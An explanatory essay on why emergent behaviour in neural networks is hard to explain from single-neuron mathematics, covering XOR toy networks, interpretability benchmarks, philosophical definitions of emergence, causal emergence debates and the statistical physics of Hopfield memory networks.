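# Emergent behaviour in large neural networks, and why the mathematics of single neurons does not explain it

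## What a neural network computes and what it would take to explain it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many copies of one small calculation. Each copy, called a neuron, adds up some numbers, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to other neurons. A training procedure adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that link the neurons, until the network does well on a large set of examples, so nobody writes the network's behaviour by hand. Networks trained this way recognise faces, write software and refuse some requests. People often call such behaviour emergent because the whole network has it but no single neuron does.

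Anyone who has a neural network's weights can check every step of its arithmetic, but this explains much less about its behaviour than one might expect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that its researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but "we don't understand why those mathematical operations result in the behaviors we see". A network with two neurons is enough to show how both can be true.

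### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron with inputs x1, x2, …, xn computes

a = g(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

Each w is a weight, which determines how strongly its input raises or lowers the total. The bias b is a constant, also set by training, that shifts the total. The function g is the nonlinearity, and the result a is the neuron's activation. The default choice of g, according to Kang's lecture slides on deep networks, is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

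Without g, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With ReLU, each neuron is either on (its total is positive) or off, and the network applies a different linear formula for each combination of on and off. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations and a thousand allow up to 2^1000, so nobody can understand a large network by examining every combination.

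### From neurons to a language model

Most language models are transformers, which contain more than neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes text. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

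Layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head compares the current token's vector with those at earlier positions and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on one position at a time. If x is the residual stream vector, neuron u has the activation n_u = g(x · w_in,u), and the layer adds the sum of n_u · w_out,u over all its neurons to the stream. The weights w_in,u therefore determine what a neuron responds to, and w_out,u determ​ine what it adds to the stream when it responds. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream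 has dimensions, so the neurons can't each have their own dimension.

Many recent models use a slightly more complicated formula. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the version used in Llama-type models, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, applies the nonlinearity to one of them and multiplies the result by the other. A person could still do this arithmetic on paper.

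After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, the program picks a token, and the calculation repeats with that token added to the text.

Since every layer adds to the same vector, a logit can be split into a sum of direct contributions, one for each attention head and each MLP layer. Ferrando and colleagues write out the decomposition. It doesn't explain the logit, because what a late layer adds depends on what all the earlier layers added to that vector. For example, the decomposition can show that layer 40 raised the score of *Paris* by two, but not why layer 40 did that here and doesn't do it in the next sentence.

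### Two networks with the same behaviour

Computing the logical function XOR is a task small enough to follow completely. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

A single ReLU neuron can't compute XOR. To output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), the neuron needs w1 + b = 1 and w2 + b = 1. To output 0 for (0, 0), it needs b to be zero or less. Its total for (1, 1) is then w1 + w2 + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but the correct output is 0.

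Two neurons and a weighted sum of their activations are enough. Network A is a textbook case, which Cinar and Gaussier, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, credit to the 2016 book *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

Network B has the same size and different weights:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

| x1, x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: y | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: y |
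|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every row, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which network produced them. But they compute those outputs in very different ways. In Network A, the first hidden neuron holds the number of inputs that are on, and the second corrects the total when that number is two. In Network B, one hidden neuron is active when the first input is larger, the other is active when the second is larger, and nothing in the network holds a count. None of the four hidden neurons computes XOR.

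The difference affects how the networks behave, not just how one describes them. On the input (0.5, 0.5), which is not part of the task, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Switching off the second neuron in each makes A go wrong on (1, 1) and B go wrong on (0, 1).

Something similar happens with networks that are trained rather than written by hand. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions.

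Even one fixed network can be explained in several ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They searched all its sub-networks and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each of these had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When they repeated this with two to five neurons per layer, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

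These counts partly reflect a lax standard. A sub-network that gives the right answers in isolation may not be the part that produces them in the intact network, and a stricter test would rule out many candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest such tests. They also report that training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, which offers mild hope that large networks that perform many tasks might be less ambiguous. But choosing the simplest candidate, the obvious tie-breaker, did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

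### Running, predicting, explaining and changing

"Understanding a network" can mean at least four different achievements, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Running a network means carrying out its arithmetic on a given input. This is the only one of the four that someone with the weights can do without further work. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe researchers who have all the weights of an image classifier and can inspect any activation, but can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to those numbers.

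Predicting means knowing what the network will do without running it. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand an equation when we can say something about its solutions without solving it. They write that they would be reluctant to say they understood a brain circuit if they could foresee its behaviour only by simulating it in full. They apply the same test to artificial networks, where researchers know every connection and the whole training history.

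The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, has created a way to score explanations of a network. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). One family of these networks takes in a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. ARC's challenge is to work out from a network's weights how often it will be right, at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

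For a network with 10 parameters, this works very well. The ARC researchers divided the possible inputs into regions, found the linear formula in each, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They only partly explained a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons. They could show that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and that another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. They could analyze five neurons this way, but not most of the other eleven, which have dense connections. Their partial explanation never produced a competitive estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy.

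ARC's standard is strict, and a researcher who accepted a rough explanation could claim to understand much larger networks. But the strictness is useful when a danger is too rare to find by testing. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when three independent conditions hold, each true for one input in a million. ARC's *Competing with sampling* works through a case like this. Estimating the danger by testing random inputs would take around 10^18 runs, while someone who knows the network's structure can study the conditions separately with about three million.

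To explain a behaviour, we have to say what in the network produces it. A printed table of network A's four outputs predicts them perfectly without explaining them, whereas "it counts the inputs and cancels the total at two" does explain them. Lillicrap and Kording add that an explanation has to be compact. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, although 255,168 different games are possible, but nobody has found anything comparable for Go. They suspect that networks with human-like abilities are more like Go, because so much of what such a network contains comes from a complicated world. For example, no principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil. They recommend explaining the training procedure instead, because it fits on a few pages.

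That advice seems to give up too early. A telephone directory is also incompressible, but the rule for looking up a number in it is short. A network could likewise store a vast number of facts and still use a mechanism that people can describe. An account of training also explains why a network became good at its task, but not why it gives a particular answer to a particular input, since the same training procedure could in principle produce different networks. ARC differs from Lillicrap and Kording in another way, by treating an explanation as a mechanical estimate of how well the network performs, whether or not a person could read it. ARC concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

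An explanation of how a network works can help someone change it deliberately. In network A, replacing the output weight −2 with −1 makes the network compute "at least one input is on". No change to network B's output weights can do this, because B's hidden neurons have the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its output must be the same for both. Someone who knew how each network works would know this before trying. But people also change networks without this knowledge, by training them further on new examples. Anthropic notes that experimenters can also silence or stimulate any neuron in an artificial network and observe the effect. A successful intervention of that kind is evidence about the mechanism, but usually well short of a full account of it.

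### Where chance comes in

The worked example is deterministic, but chance can enter in three places. The units themselves may be noisy, as biological neurons are. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs of the same procedure can produce different networks. Finally, a language model's program may draw the next token at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question.

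None of this is why networks are hard to explain. ARC's 432-parameter network has no random step, so the same ten numbers always give the same answer, yet its workings remain mostly unexplained. By contrast, if we attached a fair coin to network B and let heads reverse its answer, every part of the resulting machine would have a complete explanation, but nobody could predict its next output.

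## What emergence means, and which meanings fit neural networks

Many people would call the behaviour of ARC's 432-parameter network emergent, but a network can be emergent in one sense of the word and not in another. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) writes that emergent phenomena seem to arise from underlying processes and yet be somehow autonomous from them. A tornado, for example, is made only of air and water, yet it holds together and moves as one thing. Definitions of emergence differ mainly over what "autonomous" means.

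### New concepts at each level

The physicist Philip Anderson gave a famous statement of the idea in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepts that all ordinary matter, including brains, obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is superconductivity, in which some very cold materials lose all electrical resistance. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did so.

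Anderson's general explanation is broken symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The laws of physics favour neither orientation, and the pyramid turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so neither orientation lasts. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips between its left-handed and right-handed forms, so chemists have to treat its handedness as a real property, although the underlying laws are the same as for ammonia. In very large systems such as crystals, these changes can be so sharp that physicists need new concepts, such as rigidity, to describe the result.

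A computer program could be emergent in Anderson's sense, since knowing a program's rules is very different from knowing their consequences. But Anderson gives no test for when a new concept is necessary and not just convenient. On a loose reading, even payroll software would count as emergent, because people explain it in terms of salaries instead of transistors.

His advice about method is more useful. He expected that working up from the parts would be nearly impossible, but that working down from a known phenomenon could be very fruitful. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) similarly recommends sorting language models' behaviours into categories that explain performance on many tasks, then using those categories to guide the search for mechanisms.

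### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau's definition is more exact. It applies to a system whose parts change from moment to moment according to a rule, and to a property of the whole that consists entirely of facts about the parts. The property is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but "only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly to see what happens.

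Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Anyone who has watched four steps can say where it will be after a million, so its position is not weakly emergent. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in no obvious order. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

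This definition also applies to systems with randomness, because Bedau counts each chance event as an external condition. Whoever runs the simulation gets a list of these events along with the starting state. For a language model that picks its tokens at random, the list could come from the seed, the number that fixes the program's sequence of random choices.

Bedau argues that weak emergence doesn't depend on human limitations, because even an enormously powerful calculator would have to simulate the system to predict its behaviour. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson that the definition can only concern our knowledge of the system, not the system itself. Whichever view is right, the practical question for neural networks is whether we can work out the behaviour from the weights faster than by running the network.

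The Game of Life is a program that meets Bedau's definition, but it is harder to say whether a particular neural network does. Running a network once shows what it does with one input, but a system-level behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests covers an enormous number of inputs. Bedau allows for this by extending the definition to laws that nobody could derive without simulating many different starting conditions. The error rate of ARC's 10-parameter network is not weakly emergent, because the researchers calculated it from the weights without sampling. The question is open for the 432-parameter network, because ARC's failure to find a good shortcut doesn't prove that none exists.

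Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. In his 2006 essay *Strong and Weak Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but nobody could deduce the truths about it from the lower-level truths, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Bedau discusses a related version by the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, in which the property of the whole also directly influences the parts, in addition to the effects the parts have on one another. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same papers from 25 years earlier.

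No output of a neural network can be strongly emergent. The weights, the input and any random numbers fix every output, so anyone who has them can deduce the output by doing the arithmetic. O'Connor's version would be easy to detect, because some neuron's activation would differ from the value its formula gives even though the hardware was working correctly. This argument covers only what networks do and leaves open whether one could be conscious.

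### Emergence as a shorter description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that AI researchers often call an ability emergent just because it appears suddenly in larger models. For them, emergence requires a new description of the system that is shorter than the old one and still predicts what the system will do.

Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables. For example, an engineer who models water uses its pressure and density instead of the position of every molecule. Laws that use only the summary variables form an effective theory. A good effective theory screens off the details, so once the engineer knows the pressure and density, learning where each molecule is would barely improve a forecast of the water's behaviour.

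The two small XOR networks, A and B, each have a tiny effective theory. Network A's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, s = x1 + x2. It equals s if s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s if s is larger. Network B's output is the absolute difference between the inputs, |x1 − x2|. A therefore discards the difference that B uses, although the two networks agree on all four inputs of the task.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and think the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

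- Scaling: adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the organisation changes abruptly when some quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes.
- Compression: the system itself uses condensed representations to work better.
- Novel bases: the system develops an internal "alphabet", a set of elements that it combines to encode regularities.
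- Generalization: abilities from one task help the system with different tasks.

Some researchers have cited double descent as evidence of emergence. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues reject this evidence because ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's work on an image-processing network, in which the peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights. They also doubt the comparison between language models and freezing water, because temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model stands for huge numbers of interdependent weights, a huge body of text, or both.

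Krakauer and colleagues' main example of possible compression is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it that nobody had built in. But Krakauer and colleagues note that another study described the supposed board model as a large bag of rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to predict legal moves.

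### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts with simple interactions produce something complex. A quartz crystal's electrical properties, for instance, come from many oxygen and silicon atoms acting together. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from the environment. A language model takes in facts and rules from an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts each of its weights individually.

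They think knowledge-in systems can still be emergent, such as flocks of birds and networks of simple units that store memories and correct errors in them. But they argue that impressive behaviour isn't enough to show emergence, because training may have programmed that behaviour in. At the extreme, a model could have an internal variable for every variable in the outside world, and would then need no coarse-graining. A sudden improvement isn't enough either, because even an ordinary program with no emergent behaviour may start working only when someone adds the last missing piece.

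Part of this argument seems to be about a system's history when it should be about how the system works. Krakauer and colleagues note that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because somebody intended the result. But quartz grown in factories for its electrical properties works the same way as quartz from the ground. It matters more that training adjusts each weight individually. Physicists can average over the molecules in a gas because the molecules are interchangeable, but trained neurons aren't, so averaging over them may discard what explains the behaviour.

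Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models show emergent capabilities at best, and that even there the evidence is incomplete. They find internal models of the world, such as OthelloGPT's representation of the board, the most interesting case. They see no good evidence of emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many problems with a few reusable ideas. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person without using such ideas, so their criticism is about how language models solve problems, not which problems they can solve.

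### The case that deep networks are emergent

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that deep networks are emergent in the same way as complex systems in physics and biology. The ability to recognise cats belongs to a whole network, not to any one neuron or layer. The neurons are nonlinear, and tiny changes in the starting weights can produce a very different trained network. Havlík concludes that we cannot analytically infer a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or the other way round. He grants that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, but he thinks something like Bedau's weak emergence applies to training, because we have to train a network to find out which abilities it will acquire.

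Havlík also answers researchers who say that supposedly emergent abilities are only in-context learning, meaning the model uses examples in its prompt. He replies that examples and questions are both just patterns of input at the level of neurons, and that the ability to use them still belongs to the network as a whole.

This reply is reasonable, but the main argument would also apply to networks we can explain. Network A is nonlinear and neither of its hidden neurons computes XOR, yet we can explain how it works in one sentence. ARC's calculation for the 10-parameter network is an analytical route from neurons to system-level behaviour, of the kind Havlík thinks is missing. There may be no such route for large networks, but that claim needs separate evidence. Sensitivity to the starting weights makes it hard to predict which network training will produce, but it doesn't make the finished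 network harder to explain.

Havlík's criterion for emergence is also nearly the opposite of the one used by Krakauer and colleagues. Havlík calls a network emergent because there is no short way to derive the whole from its parts, whereas Krakauer and colleagues call it emergent if the whole has a short description. Both could be true of the same network, since a system may follow simple laws that nobody can derive from its parts. If only Havlík is right, large networks have neither a short derivation nor simple laws, which would be discouraging for anyone who wants to understand them.

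### Causal emergence, with one calculation

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to quantify emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) measures how strongly a system's present state determines its next state, first using a fully detailed description of the system and then a coarse-grained one. If the coarse-grained description scores higher, Hoel calls this causal emergence.

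The score is called effective information. To calculate it, we put the system into each of its possible states equally often, let it take one step, and work out how much the state we chose tells us about the state that follows:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state, given the chosen state)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those same three states, each with probability 1/3. From state 4 it always stays in state 4. If we start it in each state equally often, all four next states have probability 1/4, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. If we know that it started in state 1, 2 or 3, the remaining uncertainty is log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, and if it started in state 4 there is none. The average is 3/4 × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so

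EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

If we now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one state, M, the system always goes from M to M and from 4 to 4. If we start it in M and in 4 equally often, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. Effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than in the full description. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer different messages but sends them reliably.

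The effect doesn't require randomness. Hoel describes a network of six deterministic logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits after coarse-graining, because many of its detailed states lead to the same next state. If each state led to its own unique next state, coarse-graining couldn't raise effective information. Artificial ReLU neurons lose distinctions in a similar way to Hoel's network, since they turn every negative total into zero.

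In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he thinks the gain is an artefact of using different starting odds in the two calculations. The system starts in one of the first three states three-quarters of the time in the four-state calculation, but starts in M only half the time in the two-state calculation. If we start it in M three-quarters of the time, the merged description also has 0.81 bits, and the gain disappears. Aaronson argues that a fair comparison can never favour the merged description, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged one.

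A related worry is that merging can combine states that behave differently. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, compare this to total cholesterol, which adds two kinds that may have opposite effects on the heart. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. Hoel's method gives a single answer by averaging over the possibilities with equal weight, which Eberhardt and Lee consider arbitrary.

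Merging states can also give wrong predictions over time, as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 never changes. If we merge states 1 and 2, the merged state has a 1/2 chance of lasting one step, so the merged description gives it a 1/4 chance of lasting two. But the real system always reaches state 3 within two steps. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore treats a coarse-graining as usable only if the summary variables reproduce the system's dynamics well and a summary state can stand in for the detailed states it covers.

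Hoel and colleagues have made several replies. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, found cases of causal emergence with all of the more than a dozen measures they examined. They also tried three ways of choosing the starting odds, and report that the choice generally didn't affect whether such cases appeared. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, defends equal odds by arguing that without them, to measure how a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to weight the switch's positions by the atoms involved. The same paper introduces a new version of the theory. This version recommends equal odds but doesn't require them, and it discards merged descriptions that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics.

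The new version survives Aaronson's test in the four-state example, but with a more modest claim. One of its scores amounts to effective information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states. With matching odds, the full description scores 0.81 out of 2, or 0.41, and the merged one scores 0.81 out of 1. The merged description is more efficient, but it contains no extra information about what happens next. That could still help researchers choose good summary variables, but it gives little support to the idea that the whole has causal powers its parts lack.

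Applying this to a language model would again require choosing how probable each input is. If every possible input were equally likely, almost all would be random strings of tokens that no user would type. A summary that works well on those might be useless for ordinary text.

### What would count as evidence

For a neural network, the definitions call for quite different evidence:

| Meaning of emergence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
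|---|---|---|
| New concepts (Anderson) | Researchers can't explain the behaviour in practice without concepts that don't apply to single neurons | An account in terms of single neurons explains it just as well |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | A proof that no method can derive the behaviour without running the network | A calculation from the weights that derives the behaviour without running the network |
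| Strong emergence (O'Connor's version) | An activation that differs from the value its formula gives, with no hardware fault | Every activation matches its formula |
| Shorter description (Krakauer and colleagues) | A few internal summary variables predict the behaviour, and changing them changes it as expected | Predictions keep improving substantially as researchers add details of individual neurons |
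| Causal emergence (Hoel) | A merged description scores higher on realistic inputs and stays consistent with the detailed dynamics | The gain depends on an unrealistic choice of inputs |

A sudden jump in a test score doesn't establish emergence under any of these definitions, although it might help researchers decide where to look. Different answers to the same question don't establish it either, since a single random choice of token can produce them. Most of the useful evidence has to come from studying the network's internals or from mathematics.

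## Solvable models: how collective behaviour arises from simple random units

Physicists have worked out the collective behaviour of one kind of neural network almost completely, even when every unit behaves randomly. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether large groups of simple neurons could compute just because they interact, much as the atoms in a magnet line up without anyone arranging them. He described a network that recalls a whole stored pattern from a damaged copy.

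### Hopfield's memory network

The network has N units, and the state S of each unit is either +1 or −1. A pattern is a list of N such values, for example the black and white pixels of a small picture. (Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, but −1 and +1 make the mathematics simpler.) To store p patterns, we set the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = (1/N) × the sum of x_i·x_j over all p patterns

where x_i is the value of unit i in a pattern. No unit has a connection to itself. The weight is positive if the two units agree in most of the patterns and negative if they disagree in most of them.

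To run the network, we put it in some starting state and pick a unit i at random. Its input h_i is the sum of w_ij·S_j over all the other units j. The unit becomes +1 if h_i is positive and −1 if it is negative. Then we pick another unit, and continue until no unit would change.

Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, gives an example with four units and one stored pattern, (+1, −1, −1, +1). The weights are +1/4 between units that agree in the pattern and −1/4 between units that disagree. The network starts from a damaged copy with the first unit wrong, (−1, −1, −1, +1). The first unit's input is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, so it switches to +1, which restores the pattern. The other three units already have inputs of the correct sign, so they don't change.

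Each unit updates using only its weights and the current states of the other units, so no stored pattern appears in the update rule. The patterns do affect the weights. But when there are several patterns, each weight depends only on how often two units agree across all of them, so no weight is specific to one pattern.

Hopfield showed why the network settles down. He defined its energy as

E = −(1/2) × the sum of w_ij·S_i·S_j over all i and j

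The part of E that involves unit i is −S_i·h_i. The update rule makes this part as low as possible by giving S_i the same sign as h_i, so an update never raises the energy. In the four-unit example, the energy falls from 0 to −1.5. Because the network has finitely many states, it must eventually reach one where no single change would lower the energy. Storing a pattern means setting the weights so that the pattern is a local minimum of the energy.

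The proof requires symmetric weights (w_ij = w_ji), but when Hopfield tried random weights without this symmetry, the network still usually reached a stable state. He also tested recall in a network with 30 units and five stored patterns. If the starting state differed from the nearest pattern in five units or fewer, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. When 12 units differed, it did so about 20% of the time.

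Many details of the individual connections hardly matter. When Hopfield replaced every weight with +1 or −1, keeping only its sign, the network could still store about 64% as many patterns at the same accuracy. *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (2025) calculates that deleting connections at random reduces capacity in proportion to the share deleted, so a network with half its connections stores half as many patterns. Predicting how well the network recalls therefore takes far less information than the value of every weight.

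### Adding noise to every unit

Now suppose each unit is unreliable. Given an input h, it becomes +1 with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2h/T))

and −1 otherwise. T is the temperature, or amount of noise. (In a language model, temperature affects only the choice of token.) If T is close to zero, the unit almost always takes the sign of its input, and if T is very large, it is nearly a coin toss.

To measure how well such a network keeps a memory, we can use its overlap with the stored pattern:

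m = (1/N) × the sum of x_i·S_i over all units

The overlap is 1 if every unit is right and 0 if only half are, which is what guessing would achieve. The share of wrong units is (1 − m)/2. Mehlig derives a law for m in a few steps, assuming that there are many units and few patterns:

1. The average state of a unit with a steady input h is P − (1 − P), which simplifies to tanh(h/T). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1.
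2. The input to unit i is approximately x_i·m. It is a sum over a great many units, so their random errors nearly cancel, and the other patterns contribute very little.
3. The average state of unit i is therefore tanh(x_i·m/T). Since x_i is +1 or −1, this equals x_i·tanh(m/T).
4. Multiplying by x_i and averaging over all the units gives m = tanh(m/T).

In this equation, an overlap of m pushes every unit towards its correct value with a certain strength, and the memory lasts only if that push is enough to keep the overlap at m.

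For T = 0.5, we start with a perfect match, m = 1. The right-hand side is tanh(2), or 0.964, and putting that value back in gives 0.959. The numbers soon settle at about 0.96. About 2% of the units are then wrong at any moment, which is about 21 units, give or take five, in a network of 1,000. Each unit is wrong about 2% of the time, so the set of wrong units keeps changing, but the network as a whole stays close to the stored memory.

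| Temperature T | Overlap m | Units wrong at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 50% |

The memory disappears at T = 1 because tanh(z) is smaller than z for positive z. If T is 1 or more, any overlap therefore shrinks towards zero with each round.

One short equation predicts how many of the 1,000 units will be wrong a minute from now, although nobody could predict which ones. The overlap is an order parameter, a single number that measures the collective state, and the equation for it is an effective theory in the sense of the previous section. Having such a theory is strong evidence for emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. But the overlap isn't weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because we can calculate it without running the network.

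Mehlig points out that the long-run error rate is much easier to calculate with noise than without it, because a noisy network reaches a steady state that theorists can analyse. A noiseless network may get stuck in one of many energy valleys, and it is hard to predict which.

If a pattern is stable, so is its mirror image, with every +1 and −1 exchanged. A noisy network of finite size will eventually jump from one to the other, so its average overlap with the pattern is zero over an unlimited time. But Mehlig notes that the chance of a jump falls very rapidly as the network grows. Anderson made a similar comparison between ammonia, which keeps turning inside out, and sugar, which never does. A large network can therefore have a memory that is permanent for practical purposes, even though a small network of the same units cannot.

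### Capacity and false memories

The equation above ignores interference between patterns, which is reasonable only if there are few patterns. When the network is in a stored pattern, each unit's input is its correct value plus "cross-talk" from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, the cross-talk is about as likely to help as to hurt, and its typical size is √(p/N). With 100 patterns and 1,000 units, that is about 0.32. A unit makes an error only if the cross-talk exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which in this example happens to fewer than one unit in a thousand.

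These first errors can cause more, because every wrong unit slightly distorts the input to all the others. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how far the errors spread. In a very large network without noise, memories survive up to a limit of about 0.138 patterns per unit. At that limit, about 1.5% of the units are wrong after the network settles. Beyond it, the overlap drops suddenly to zero, and the network loses all its memories, including those it could recall before.

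This collapse would be hard to predict from single units. The chance that a unit goes wrong in the first update rises smoothly and only slightly, from about 0.36% at the limit to 0.49% with 150 patterns per 1,000 units. Recall collapses because errors in some units cause errors in others. The change is less sharp in a finite network, but Mehlig gives the example of a network with 1,000 units that reliably recalls 137 patterns and fails with one or two more.

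The limit also depends on whether we allow errors in the stored patterns. Other researchers had proved that patterns in a network of N units are perfectly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, which is about 72 for 1,000 units. This seemed to contradict Hopfield's estimate, based on simulations, of about 0.15 patterns per unit, or 150 for 1,000 units. Amit and colleagues resolved the conflict by showing that the network can hold many more patterns if we tolerate a few errors in each.

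Amit and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from physics that lacked a rigorous justification. *The Retrieval Phase of the Hopfield Model* later proved part of their result, showing that near a stored pattern the overlap falls short of 1 by the tiny amount they had predicted. Mehlig cites precise simulations that put the limit at 0.143, slightly above the calculated value.

The network also has false memories, stable states that nobody stored. Some are mirror images of stored patterns. Others are mixtures of three patterns, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. If the patterns are random, the mixture agrees with each in about 75% of the units. Other false memories resemble no stored pattern. When Hopfield started his 30-unit network from random states, about 10% of the runs ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

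Moderate noise can remove the mixtures. Amit and colleagues report that, when there are few patterns, mixtures are stable only below T = 0.46, while the real memories remain stable up to T = 1. At T = 0.5, then, the noise puts 2% of the units in the wrong state but leaves no stable mixtures.

### Boltzmann machines and different answers to one input

Hopfield's formula sets the weights directly from the patterns. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) introduced a way for a similar network of noisy units to learn its weights from examples. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield's work, describes the Boltzmann machine as building directly on it. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

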